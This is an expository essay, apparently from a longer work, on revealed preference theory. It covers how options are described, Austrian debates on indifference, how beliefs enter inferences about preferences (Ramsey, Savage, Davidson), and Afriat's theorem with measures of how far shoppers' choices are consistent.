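We can now describe the options as she sees them. She prefers taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else to taking nothing, and she prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. With two apples in the basket, she takes one and leaves one. With only one, she can take the last apple or take nothing, so she takes nothing. Her choices don't break the condition, because the option she picked from the larger set isn't in the smaller one.

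Sen concluded that choices can't contradict each other on their own in the way that the statements "it is raining" and "it is not raining" do. Taking an apple on one occasion and leaving it on another is inconsistent only given some assumption about what the person is trying to do.

Redescribing the options makes the polite guest's choices consistent, but it can do the same for anyone's choices. The philosopher John Broome illustrated this in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering over home because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle. But Maurice can reply that staying home when he could have gone to Rome is a different option from staying home when he has turned down the mountains. He has then ranked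 four options, and the ranking contains no cycle.

His reply is reasonable, but the stamp collector in the money pump could likewise insist that stamp A when the alternative is B is a different option from stamp A when the alternative is C. Transitivity only restricts someone's preferences if the same option appears in more than one comparison. If each option's description includes its alternatives, no option does, and every series of choices between pairs is consistent. An economist would therefore learn nothing about a shopper by finding that her choices were consistent in this sense.

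Broome's solution was to treat two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to care whether he has turned down the mountains, then staying at home counts as two different outcomes for him. For the collector, getting stamp A is a single outcome if nothing could justify caring which stamp the dealer had on offer, and in that case her preferences are cyclic.

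This principle stops the slide, but somebody has to judge which differences justify a preference. That judgement is a normative assumption, which the observer can't infer from any record of choices. The principle is also hard to reconcile with Rothbard's rule about demonstrated preference. To apply the principle to Maurice, we must ask whether he could rationally prefer one way of staying at home to the other. Nobody could offer him that choice, because Rome and the mountains can't each be his only alternative at the same time.

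Broome was asking when preferences are rational. Inferring what someone prefers is a different problem, because people care about differences that shouldn't matter. A superstitious guest might refuse an apple from a basket of thirteen, and if the number matters to her, it would be a mistake to call her inconsistent because it shouldn't. For inferring preferences, a better limit is to accept a finer description of the options only if there is evidence for it besides the choice it makes consistent. If Sen's guest minds taking the last apple, she should also leave the last biscuit, and she should happily take the apple when nobody else is there to want it. If she does neither, the observer seems to have invented her manners to make her choices look consistent. This check also assumes that she cares about the same things at the next dinner.

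### Indifference

The dispute among Austrian economists about indifference also depends on how an action is described. Rothbard argued in *Utility Theory* that indifference "can never be demonstrated by action", because every action is a choice and every choice shows a definite preference. If a man doesn't care whether he uses 5.1 or 5.2 ounces of butter, he will never have occasion to choose between them, and will use butter in larger amounts. Rothbard also discussed Buridan's ass, which in the philosophers' fable starves halfway between two equally attractive bales of hay because it has no reason to go to either. He pointed out that the ass has a third option, to starve, which it ranks below both bales. It would let chance decide between the bales, perhaps by flipping a coin, and he claimed that the coin has then enabled it to "establish a preference".

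That last step is hard to accept. If the coin had come down the other way, the ass would have gone to the other bale. It preferred following the coin to standing still, but the coin didn't make the left-hand hay more attractive. Caplan says he is often indifferent between the colours of clothes. He picks one, but knows he wouldn't mind tossing a coin for it. An onlooker who sees him take the green sweater can't tell whether he prefers green to blue or doesn't care.

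*Choice and Indifference* (2010), a critique of Rothbard's view from within the Austrian school, argues that that view can't account for decisions in which several actions are tied for best. The obvious alternative is that choosing an option shows a weak preference, meaning that the chooser ranked nothing else available above it. On this reading, Caplan's purchase shows that he didn't prefer the blue sweater, but not whether he preferred the green one.

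Nozick objected that Austrian economists need indifference for their own theory. The law of diminishing marginal utility concerns further units of the same good, and Nozick asked what makes two things units of the same good. Suppose there are two identical heaps of some material and everyone prefers the left-hand one. The heaps will fetch different prices, so for an economist they are different commodities. Things belong to one commodity only if people are indifferent between them. Rothbard himself had written that a man valued any one pound of his butter exactly as much as any other.

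Wysocki explains why Austrian economists can't define "the same good" as whatever obeys the law of diminishing marginal utility. The law would then be true by definition, because units that didn't diminish in value wouldn't count as the same good. He thinks Nozick was too strict in requiring everybody to be indifferent between the units, since two things can be the same good for one person and different goods for another. But he accepts that the law is trivial without an independent account of sameness.

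Block imagined a man with 100 pounds of butter who decides to sell one and happens to pick the 72nd. Before the question of selling arose, Block said, all the pounds were equal to him. Once he decides to sell, according to Block, he has two goods, the pound he gives up and the 99 he keeps, and he prefers the 99. Wysocki replies that if the pounds were equally useful to the man, their usefulness can't explain why he sold the 72nd, and if he really preferred to part with the 72nd, the pounds weren't equal to him before.

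If the man must have preferred to sell the very pound he sold, as Block reasons, he must also have preferred to pick it up with the hand he used, at the very second he did. In that case no two things would ever be units of the same good. People's wants are normally much less specific than what happens. Wysocki quotes Davidson's remark that someone who turns on a light does so at a precise moment and in a particular way, although an indefinitely large number of other actions would have satisfied his want. Wysocki's later *Rejoinder to Block on indifference* charges that Block's idea of choice comes perilously close to behaviourism, the error that Austrians accuse others of. Someone who counts every detail of an event as chosen no longer needs to ask what the person had in mind. Block (2024) rejects the charge.

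Hoppe answers Nozick with the point about descriptions, which he takes from Searle. When Searle walks to Hyde Park, he also moves in the general direction of Patagonia and wears out his shoes, but neither of these is what he thinks he is doing. In the same way, Hoppe argues, the man with the butter gives up a pound of butter for some money. He does give up the 72nd pound, but this isn't part of the description under which he acts. His action shows that he prefers the money to a pound of butter, but no preference among the pounds.

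Hoppe's hardest case is a mother who sees her two sons, Peter and Paul, drowning. She loves them equally but can save only one, and she saves Peter. According to Hoppe, this demonstrates that she prefers one rescued child to none, not that she loves Peter more. If the correct description of her action is that she rescued Peter in particular, then she wasn't indifferent between her sons. Hudík (2011), in *A Note on Nozick's Problem*, reaches a similar position. He agrees with Nozick that economists can't define a stock of a commodity without indifference, but holds that they can put the indifference into the description of the options, as "a pound of butter" does, and still rank those options strictly.

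Hoppe is surely right that people don't choose everything they bring about. He notes that anyone who sets off on a walk must start with one foot or the other, and usually doesn't choose which. His defence of Rothbard's slogan is weaker, because he defines choice so as to exclude indifference. If choosing between two things means preferring one of them, nobody can choose between things that are equal to him. But a man with several pounds that are equal to him can still hand over one and keep the rest.

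Accepting the solution also means giving up Rothbard's claim that we can deduce a preference from a choice we observe. Suppose an observer on the bank sees the mother bring Peter out of the water. To learn whether she preferred Peter, he must know whether she meant to save Peter in particular or just to save a child. But he can't know that without knowing whether she had a preference between her sons, which is what he wanted to find out. Hoppe accepts that observation won't settle the question and says we must ask the person. But Rothbard distrusted such answers, and the mother has good reason to say she loved both boys equally.

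Hoppe suggests a test of indifference that doesn't depend on a person's word. Someone who is indifferent between his ten-dollar notes will let the other party to an exchange pick the note. This works well for money. But a mother who loved Peter more might beg a lifeguard to choose for her so that she would never have to live with having chosen.

Wysocki borrows a test from the British philosopher Derek Parfit for deciding which details belong in a description. A detail belongs only if its absence would have changed the person's decision. Parfit imagines stealing a wallet from a woman dressed in white who is eating strawberries and reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. He would still have stolen it if she had worn red or been eating blueberries, so a description of the principle he acted on should leave out her white clothes and the strawberries.

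The test needs care when two options are available at once. The mother would have dived in for either Peter or Paul if he had been alone in the water, but she may still have had a preference when both were drowning. Peter was the easier one to reach. If she would have swum past Paul to save Peter had the boys changed places, she preferred Peter. If she would have saved Paul instead, she was saving whichever son she could get to. An observer can't repeat the accident with the boys' places changed, so he has to rely on what he knows of her from other occasions.

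Even if the mother would have saved either boy, she may not have been indifferent between them. A man who is indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will take whichever comes with an extra cent, but she wouldn't let a cent, or even a thousand dollars, decide between her sons. Philosophers often treat such resistance to small improvements as a sign that a person has no ranking of two options, rather than ranking them equally. The sign isn't decisive here, because she may see saving a son for money as a different and much worse act than saving him, so the answer again depends on how she sees her options.

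### The behaviourist's answer

Little, the behaviourist whom Rothbard attacked, thought none of this was needed. In his 1949 article *A Reformulation of the Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, he held that if someone's behaviour is consistent, it must be possible to explain it without referring to anything but behaviour. Sen's guest is an obvious difficulty for this view, because whether her behaviour is consistent depends on how we describe her options, and we can't get that description from her behaviour alone.

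A behaviourist in Little's tradition can reasonably reply that the theorist is free to use whichever descriptions predict best. A supermarket can forecast its apple sales by barcode without asking whether customers mean to eat the apples or paint them. If "apple" predicts badly at dinner parties, the theorist can switch to "last apple in the basket", which a camera could record as easily as the fruit's colour, without mentioning manners. He can treat signatures the same way. People who sign contracts to buy houses nearly always go on to pay for them, so the occasional signature made as a joke will add only a small error to the forecast.

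This reply also answers Broome's worry, at least for prediction. A theorist who described every option anew each time it appeared would have no past cases to learn from, so he could predict nothing. This gives him a reason to keep his descriptions coarse without taking a view on which preferences are rational.

But the reply makes consistency depend on how the theorist chooses to describe behaviour, so Little can't start from the bare fact that someone behaves consistently. The theorist's data also include more than movements. A record of sales distinguishes a customer who buys an apple from one who steals it or carries it to the till for a friend. Whoever designed the record relied on an ordinary understanding of what people in shops are doing.

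The behaviourist has also given up the claim to have found a preference. Suppose a shopper has bought the same brand of coffee every week for a year, and it has always been the cheapest. "He buys this brand" and "he buys the cheapest" fit the record equally well, but they describe different preferences and lead to different forecasts for the week when another brand becomes cheaper. The behaviourist can wait for that week and see. An economist advising on a change that hasn't happened yet, as with the Danish car taxes, must decide now which description to rely on, and it will be the right one only if it identifies what the shopper responds to.

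Similarly, the camera over the fruit basket can record that one apple is left, but not whether the guest believes it is the last one. If she thinks there is a crate of apples in the kitchen, she won't see herself as taking the last apple, and she will take it.

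## How beliefs enter the inference

An observer who doesn't know that the guest expects more apples in the kitchen will wrongly conclude that she puts fruit before manners.

In a simpler example from Guala, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes both are open, and goes there too. The two men make the same choice despite having opposite preferences.

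An observer who knew what Tony believed wouldn't conclude that he prefers Bella Napoli, but she may have only his behaviour to infer his beliefs from. If she already knows that he prefers Vesuvio, she can infer from his walking past it that he thinks it is closed. An observer must know a person's beliefs to infer their preferences from their choices, and vice versa.

Samuelson's theory of demand avoided this circularity by assuming that shoppers know everything they need to about the goods. That assumption is reasonable when someone buys bread at a marked price, but much less so when they buy a used car.

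### The argument from belief

The philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman used the circle against the behaviourist view that preferences are just patterns of choice. Beck (2024) sets out the reasoning in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. What people choose depends on their beliefs as well as their preferences. Someone who prefers vegetarian food orders falafel because she believes it is vegetarian. If she stopped believing this, she would order something else, even though her preference hadn't changed. If preferences were just choices, a record of someone's choices would be enough to establish her preferences. The example of Tony and Vincent shows that it isn't, so preferences are not choices.

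A behaviourist can't define a belief by behaviour without also specifying what the person wants. A man who wants to eat at Vesuvio but believes it is closed will go elsewhere, while a burglar with the same belief may go in. Rosenberg argued that the behaviourist can therefore define either beliefs or desires by behaviour only if the other is known from another source.

Another reply is to count beliefs among the circumstances of a choice. Preferring falafel to a kebab then means choosing falafel in circumstances that include believing it is falafel. Guala objects that this brings back the psychological concepts that behaviourists wanted to remove. The objection succeeds against anyone who dropped preferences because mental states can't be observed, but it has less force against an economist who only wants to avoid theories of motivation.

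The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends a position of the second kind. Suppose Sam swallows a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Thoma would describe the option as Sam saw it, including any feature he believed the food had, provided he would have chosen differently without that belief. Beck replies that the obvious reason a belief about a feature changes Sam's choice is that he cares about the feature. Thoma's list of relevant features would then just be a list of Sam's motives. Thoma could answer that an observer can compile the list by changing Sam's beliefs and watching what he does, without explaining why his choices change. But the observer still has to know when she has changed his beliefs, so she isn't working from choices alone.

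Games make the difficulty worse. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists confused a reasonable demand for testable theories with a ban on mentioning subjective states, and that the mistake is especially plain in game theory. Suppose one player moves first and the other's reply decides the outcome. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out that the first player never chooses between the outcomes that depend on the reply. If preferences were choices, she would have no preferences among those outcomes. Yet her opening move depends on how she ranks them and on what she expects the other player to do.

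The argument from belief shows that an observer can't infer a preference from a single choice without knowing the beliefs behind it. But it doesn't rule out inferring preferences from a large set of choices, just as several equations together may have a unique solution even though one equation with two unknowns does not.

### Ramsey's half-believed proposition

Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, found a way to build such a set. He assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's degree of belief that it will happen. The first step is to find a proposition that the person believes to degree one half.

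Suppose the concert-goer prefers the concert to the film, and an observer offers him two bets on a coin. With one bet he gets the concert on heads and the film on tails. With the other he gets the film on heads and the concert on tails. If he thought heads more likely, he would want the better prize on heads. So if he is indifferent between the bets, he must think heads and tails equally likely. Writing *h* for his degree of belief in heads, and *c* and *f* for the values of the concert and the film, his indifference means that

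*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f* = *hf* + (1 − *h*)*c*

which simplifies to (2*h* − 1)(*c* − *f*) = 0. Because he prefers the concert, *c* and *f* differ, so *h* must be one half. The observer has measured a belief, and all she needed to know about his preferences was that he isn't indifferent between the two prizes.

She can now use the coin to compare differences in value. *Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride and Marion, 2023) gives the algebra. Suppose four outcomes are worth *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* to him. If he is indifferent between "*a* on heads, *d* on tails" and "*b* on heads, *c* on tails", the probabilities of one half cancel and *a* + *d* = *b* + *c*. Then *a* − *b* = *c* − *d*, so the step from *b* to *a* is as large as the step from *d* to *c*.

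With home set at 0 and the concert at 1, a lecture he values exactly as much as a toss-up between them is worth 0.5. If he values the film exactly as much as a toss-up between the concert and the lecture, the film is worth 0.75. The observer can then measure his other beliefs. Suppose he is indifferent between the film for certain and a bet that gives him the concert if a horse wins a race and an evening at home if it loses. His degree of belief that the horse will win must be 0.75.

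The method works only if he doesn't care about the coin or the horse for its own sake. Ramsey called a proposition of this kind "ethically neutral". Suppose the observer instead uses a football match in which the man's team is playing, with champagne and a book as the prizes. The man always prefers the champagne, but by twice as much after a win, when he has something to celebrate. If he thinks his team has a one-third chance of winning, he will be indifferent between "champagne if they win, book if they don't" and the reverse, and the observer would wrongly conclude that he thinks the chance is one half.

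Experimenters have to take care to find an event that is neutral in this sense. In the 1950s Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel ran experiments based on Ramsey's idea, using a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three so that nobody would favour either one. Philosophers have also questioned whether anything is strictly neutral. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a new theorem designed to avoid assuming that something is.

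### Savage's method

The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), started from a person's ranking of every possible bet, where a bet assigns a prize to each "state", or way the world might turn out. If someone would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a certain horse for the same prize, she thinks rain is more likely. The observer can measure her belief by comparing rain with draws from a very large lottery. If she would rather bet on rain than on 69 of 100 equally likely tickets, but would rather bet on 71 tickets than on rain, her degree of belief in rain is about 0.7.

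To infer a person's probabilities from her choices between bets, Savage needed her preferences to meet certain conditions. If two bets pay the same in some state, that state must not affect which one she prefers. She must rank the prizes in the same order whichever state occurs, and which event she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Savage proved that if her ranking of bets meets these and some technical conditions, it is the ranking by expected utility for exactly one set of probabilities and a utility scale that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

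People's bets don't always fit a single set of probabilities. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg (1961), an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red more likely. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black more likely. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, complains that philosophers still concentrate on expected utility and tend to ignore the newer models of choice under uncertainty that decision theorists use and test. An economist who adopts one of those models may infer different beliefs from the same bets.

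Nobody could demonstrate, in Rothbard's sense, a ranking this large. An observer who combines bets from different days must assume that the person's beliefs, as well as their tastes, stayed the same.

### When the value of a prize depends on the state

Even a complete ranking that meets all of Savage's conditions doesn't determine what the person believes. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter about a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. If the man prefers a bet that pays if she lives, he may think she will probably live, or he may just care much less about money if she dies.

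Consider two husbands in this position, and let the prize be £100:

| | | Wife lives | Wife dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First husband | Degree of belief | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| | Utility of the prize | 1 | 1 |
| | Belief × utility | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second husband | Degree of belief | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| | Utility of the prize | 2 | 1/3 |
| | Belief × utility | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the second husband's utilities for all other prizes are also twice the first's when the wife lives and a third of the first's when she dies, every bet has the same expected utility for both men. They will therefore make the same choices among any bets on the operation, even though the first expects her to live and the second expects her to die. Savage's method assigns both men a probability of 0.8 that she lives and 0.2 that she dies, because it assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. The second husband still meets Savage's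 conditions, since he ranks the prizes in the same order whether she lives or dies and would rather bet on her living whatever the prize.

Looking for more everyday behaviour won't help much. If the second husband buys a black suit, for example, that is another bet, because the suit is useful to him if his wife dies. An observer also can't tell from the bets how much either man wants his wife to live. The value he places on her survival adds the same amount to the expected utility of every bet he could make, so it never affects which one he picks.

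Describing the prize more fully, as "£100 with his wife alive", would make its value independent of the state, but Savage's method could not then be applied. The method requires bets that attach any prize to any state, and nobody can offer a man £100 with his wife alive in the event that she dies.

The probabilities inferred from a person's bets also depend on which prize is assumed to have a constant value, and the bets don't show which prize that should be. In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point with bets in dollars and yen. For a simpler version, suppose a pound will be worth either one dollar or two, and a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If dollars have a constant value for her, she thinks the two cases equally likely. She will also be indifferent between winning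 two pounds in the first case and one pound in the second, since either is worth two dollars. If pounds have a constant value for her, she thinks the second case twice as likely as the first.

The two husbands will place the same bets on the operation until something changes their beliefs. Suppose a surgeon tells them that the chance of survival is exactly one half, and both accept it. The first husband now values the prize equally on either outcome. The second values it six times as much if his wife lives, because 0.5 × 2 is 1 and 0.5 × 1/3 is 1/6. They will now choose differently, but the observer can tell them apart only if she knows that both believed the surgeon.

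### Interpreting words along with choices

Ramsey and Savage also assume that people understand the bets. A man who uses "heads" for the side with the number on it will think he is choosing a different bet from the one the observer has in mind. So the observer has to work out what the man means by his words, as well as what he believes and prefers.

Davidson illustrated this with the ketch and the yawl, two kinds of sailing boat that differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. His remark depends on both his beliefs and the meaning of his words, just as Tony's dinner depends on his beliefs and preferences.

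In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language but can notice which sentences he holds true, and when. If he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby and not otherwise, she can guess that it means "It is raining". Her guess depends on assuming that he is usually right about the weather. This assumption applies what Davidson, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, called the principle of charity, which says that an interpreter should take people to be mostly consistent, and mostly right, by her own standards.

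Davidson later brought in desires. He proposed to start from a speaker's preferring one sentence to be true rather than another, which an interpreter might detect before she knows what either sentence means. For this he used a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey in which each sentence has both a probability and a desirability. If a sentence that is bound to be true has desirability 0, then for any sentence *s*

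P(*s*)D(*s*) + P(not-*s*)D(not-*s*) = 0

where P stands for probability and D for desirability. Suppose that learning that his lottery ticket had won would be worth 999 to a man, and learning that it had lost would be worth −1. He must think his chance of winning is one in a thousand, because the bad news is hardly a disappointment. The interpreter first uses the pattern of preferences to find which expressions work like "not" and "or". She then works out degrees of belief and desire, and finally uses the way his beliefs change with his surroundings to work out what his other sentences mean.

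All this is a sketch of what would be possible in principle, and nobody has interpreted a stranger this way. Jeffrey's theory also has a gap, because except in special cases, more than one assignment of probabilities fits all of a person's preferences.

### What the presumption of rationality rests on

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) interpret another of Sen's dinner guests charitably. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices, but Dietrich and List think calling him irrational would be a bad explanation, since he may be too polite to take the largest apple on offer. Or he may want his hosts to think well of him, and his choices don't show which motive he has. Dietrich and List would look for wider evidence, such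 as what he says about his reasons or what he does in other situations.

An observer who refuses to call the guest irrational is relying on a presumption she held before she watched him. Davidson thought she had to presume this, because nothing counts as a belief or a desire unless it fits with many others. Suppose we say that Tony believes Vesuvio is closed, but he books a table there for tonight, tells his friends to meet him there and isn't surprised when a waiter seats him. We would have no reason left to say that he believes it. On this view, an interpreter who found no coherence in anything a creature did would have no grounds for attributing beliefs and desires to it, and so no grounds for calling its mind irrational.

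If Davidson is right, economists can't claim to have discovered that people are roughly consistent, but they can still discover particular failures. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Most of their subjects judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, though a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. The subjects might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried adding the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". More than half the subjects still made the error. That result counts against one charitable reading of their answers, but the experimenters still had to assume that their subjects understood the rest of the question.

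So interpretation in general requires the presumption, though evidence can overturn it on a particular point. The presumption doesn't establish that there is anything to interpret, since Galileo's ball would also count as perfectly rational if we credited it with a wish to reach the bottom of the slope. Tony differs from the ball because information affects where he goes. If a friend tells him that Vesuvio is open after all, he will probably turn round. We can test an AI system in the same way, whatever it is made of.

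An interpreter can't use coherence to choose between the two husbands either, because both are coherent. She can tell them apart if she knows that the surgeon put the chance of survival at 80% and also presumes that people believe what they have good evidence for. That presumption is about what a man in the husband's position ought to believe. She could also presume how much he ought to care about money after his wife's death, but this would be a normative assumption about his wants, which his bets can't confirm.

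The philosopher Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that charity goes wrong if it means making people right as often as possible. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. We could make Paul's remark true by taking him to mean the man in the garden, but he obviously means the man he can see. Grandy proposed attributing to people the mistakes we would make in their place. For Tony, that means finding out whether he has seen a notice on Vesuvio's door, even an old one that the owner forgot to take down.

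## Whether preferences stay the same between choices

The man's choice of the concert doesn't show how he ranked the film against staying at home. An observer could wait for an evening with no concert and see what he does, but by then he may have changed his mind. The same problem affects any attempt to learn more about someone's preferences than which option they rank highest. Even Ramsey's method requires the observer to combine choices that the person made one after another.

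### Consistency and constancy

Many economists would call someone irrational for picking A over B, later B over C, and later still C over A. Mises disagreed. In *Human Action* (1949), he argued that nobody performs two actions at once, so the choices belong to three different times, and an observer may not combine them into a single preference scale, however short the intervals. In his view, they show only that the person's valuations changed.

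Rothbard used this argument against Samuelson. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, he distinguished consistency, having transitive preferences at one time, from constancy, having the same preferences over time. He accepted that inconsistency might be irrational but saw nothing irrational in changing one's mind. He complained that revealed preference theorists thought they were assuming only consistency when they were also assuming constancy.

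The distinction is sound, since a man who preferred beer to wine at twenty and wine to beer at fifty hasn't contradicted himself. But if observers may never combine two choices, they can never find anyone inconsistent. On Mises's account, the stamp collector who pays for three trades and ends up with her original stamp has only changed her mind between trades. David Gordon, writing for the Mises Institute, accepts this consequence and says that the question of transitivity doesn't arise for Austrians. Mises makes choices consistent by giving each preference its own date, as Broome's Maurice did by describing each option more finely.

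An observer could test whether preferences are consistent while assuming little about whether they stay constant. Mises noted that a plan can contradict itself, and a person can commit to a plan in a single act. Suppose a grocer asks a shopper to write on one form what she would buy under each of several price lists, then draws a list at random and sells her what she wrote. Her answers have real consequences, unlike answers to the questionnaires that Rothbard dismissed. If her answers formed a cycle, she could still say that her tastes had changed between the first line and the last, but few people would believe her. Economists usually have to work with purchases made weeks apart, and a change of taste over that time is much easier to believe.

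### A shopper who switches fruit

Consider a shopper who spends $8 on fruit in each of two weeks:

| | Four apples | Four pears |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apple $2, pear $1 | $8 (she buys these) | $4 |
| Week 2: apple $1, pear $2 | $4 | $8 (she buys these) |

Each week she could have afforded the fruit she didn't buy, so her purchases break the weak axiom. She would also have had plenty of money left over, since $8 would have bought four pears and two apples in the first week, and four apples and two pears in the second. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no single ranking can explain both purchases.

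Suppose a shopper chooses apples over pears one week and pears over apples the next. She may have no settled ranking of the two and take whatever catches her eye, in which case she is inconsistent. Her taste may have changed, so that she now likes apples less. Or she may have learned something. Perhaps she wanted sweet fruit in both weeks, expected the apples to be sweeter, and found when she got home that they weren't. In that case her preference for sweet fruit stayed the same while her preference between apples and pears changed, so whether her preferences were constant depends on how we describe her options.

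An observer could check what she buys when the first week's prices return. If she has stopped liking apples or learned that they are sour, she should buy pears again. If she has no settled ranking, she may buy either, and over several such weeks she will probably buy both. If she reliably goes back to apples, her tastes may not have changed. She bought the more expensive fruit each week, so she may be taking a high price as a sign of quality. The weak axiom doesn't allow for this, since it treats four apples as the same option at any price.

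To tell a change of taste from learning, the observer needs to know what the shopper found out, because bringing back the old prices won't distinguish them. If she learned that this shop's apples are sour, a free slice of a sweet one might persuade her to buy them again, but it wouldn't if she no longer likes sweet apples. She may also say she regrets the first week's purchase, which makes sense if she was mistaken about the apples but not if she enjoyed them at the time.

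This evidence helps only if tastes don't change too easily. If they could change at any moment for no reason, another change in taste could explain any purchase in the third week. The observer has to assume, for instance, that people don't stop liking apples and then like them again every time the price changes.

### Afriat's theorem

Two purchases are easy to check by hand, but for longer records economists use a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. A shopper reveals a preference for one bundle over another if she buys it when the other costs no more, and a strict preference if the other costs less. Her record satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if no chain of these comparisons that includes a strict preference leads from a bundle back to itself. Afriat proved that a finite record satisfies GARP if and only if a continuous utility function that rises with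 the amount of goods can explain it.

No utility function can fit such a cycle, which is the easy half of the theorem. More surprisingly, any record without such cycles can be fitted by a utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that the result would be trivial without the requirement that more is better. Someone indifferent between all bundles could buy anything, so a utility function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any record.

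To construct the utility function, the proof assigns each purchase *t* a utility *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ, which represents the value of an extra dollar at that purchase. For any two purchases *s* and *t*, these numbers must satisfy

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ(cost of bundle *s* at prices *t* − cost of bundle *t* at prices *t*)

For the fruit, where both differences in cost are 4 − 8 = −4, this gives

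*u*(pears) ≤ *u*(apples) − 4λ₁

*u*(apples) ≤ *u*(pears) − 4λ₂

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −4(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. A computer can check the same inequalities for a record of hundreds of purchases.

Afriat's theorem uses one utility function for the whole record, so it assumes that preferences are constant as well as consistent. If a record violates GARP, no fixed ranking of the bundles explains it, but the violation doesn't show why. If the record satisfies GARP, a fixed ranking could have produced it, though usually many rankings could have. A record can also satisfy GARP because no purchases could have violated it, as when prices never change and the shopper always spends her whole budget.

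### Measuring the size of a violation

Most real records fail GARP. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, examined two years of drinks purchases by 267 American households, with 39 to 52 fortnightly observations for each. Only 16 satisfied GARP, even though the researchers had already dropped a few households with very poor scores. Economists therefore also measure how badly a record fails.

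Afriat's own measure shrinks the shopper's budgets until the violations disappear. The woman buying fruit spent $8 each week and could have bought the other fruit for $4, so the violation disappears once her budgets shrink by half. Her score is 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, interpret a score below 1 as a sign that someone is spending more than necessary to reach the utility she is aiming for.

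Other measures give her these scores:

| Measure | What it measures | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Houtman–Maks index | Largest share of purchases that satisfy GARP together | 1 of 2 |
| Money pump index | What a trader could make from her violations, as a share of her spending | $8 of $16, or 50% |
| Minimum cost index | Cheapest set of comparisons to discard so that no cycle remains, as a share of her spending | $4 of $16, or 25% |

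The money pump would work if the prices kept alternating and she kept switching. A trader could buy each fruit in the week it cost $4 and sell it to her for $8 the next.

These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose another shopper buys four apples and four pears at the first week's prices, then two apples and five pears at the second week's, spending $12 each time. The second batch would have cost $9 in the first week, and the first batch would have cost exactly $12 in the second, so she violates GARP. If she had bought very slightly fewer apples and more pears in the first week, she would have satisfied it. Afriat's measure gives her a perfect score, while the Houtman–Maks index discards one of her two purchases. Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that no measure can both give a perfect score only to records that satisfy GARP and avoid jumping when the data change slightly.

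A poor score is evidence that a shopper chose badly only if her preferences stayed the same throughout. If her taste changed from apples to pears between the two weeks, she got what she wanted each week and wasted nothing. The trader profited by selling her pears when she wanted them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, give another reason not to treat consistency scores as measures of good judgement. They compared two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China with 22 investment choices the same people made in an experiment. Customers who scored well in the supermarket were no more likely to score well in the experiment. The season, the time of day and discounts affected consistency in the supermarket. A customer could get a poor score just because she likes stew in winter and buys more meat then.

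### Testing constancy

The economist Charles Kennedy asked what respectable science would accept the assumption that preferences stay constant, but he thought economists had to keep it because utility theory would be useless without it. Rothbard, who quoted Kennedy, was right that economists' need for the assumption doesn't make it true.

The claim that preferences are always liable to change also needs support. An Econlib essay on Austrian method argues that people know by introspection that they act for purposes, but can learn that preferences are unpredictable only by observing others. If so, we should also be able to observe how unpredictable preferences are, for which goods and over what period.

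Some constancy of preference over short periods is hard to deny. Mises himself held that the present lasts as long as the conditions and opportunities for an action do, which may be a minute for one action and a year for another. Going to a concert, for example, takes a whole evening. An observer can't say that a man is going to a concert unless she assumes that he still wants to hear the orchestra after he has found his coat and bought a ticket.

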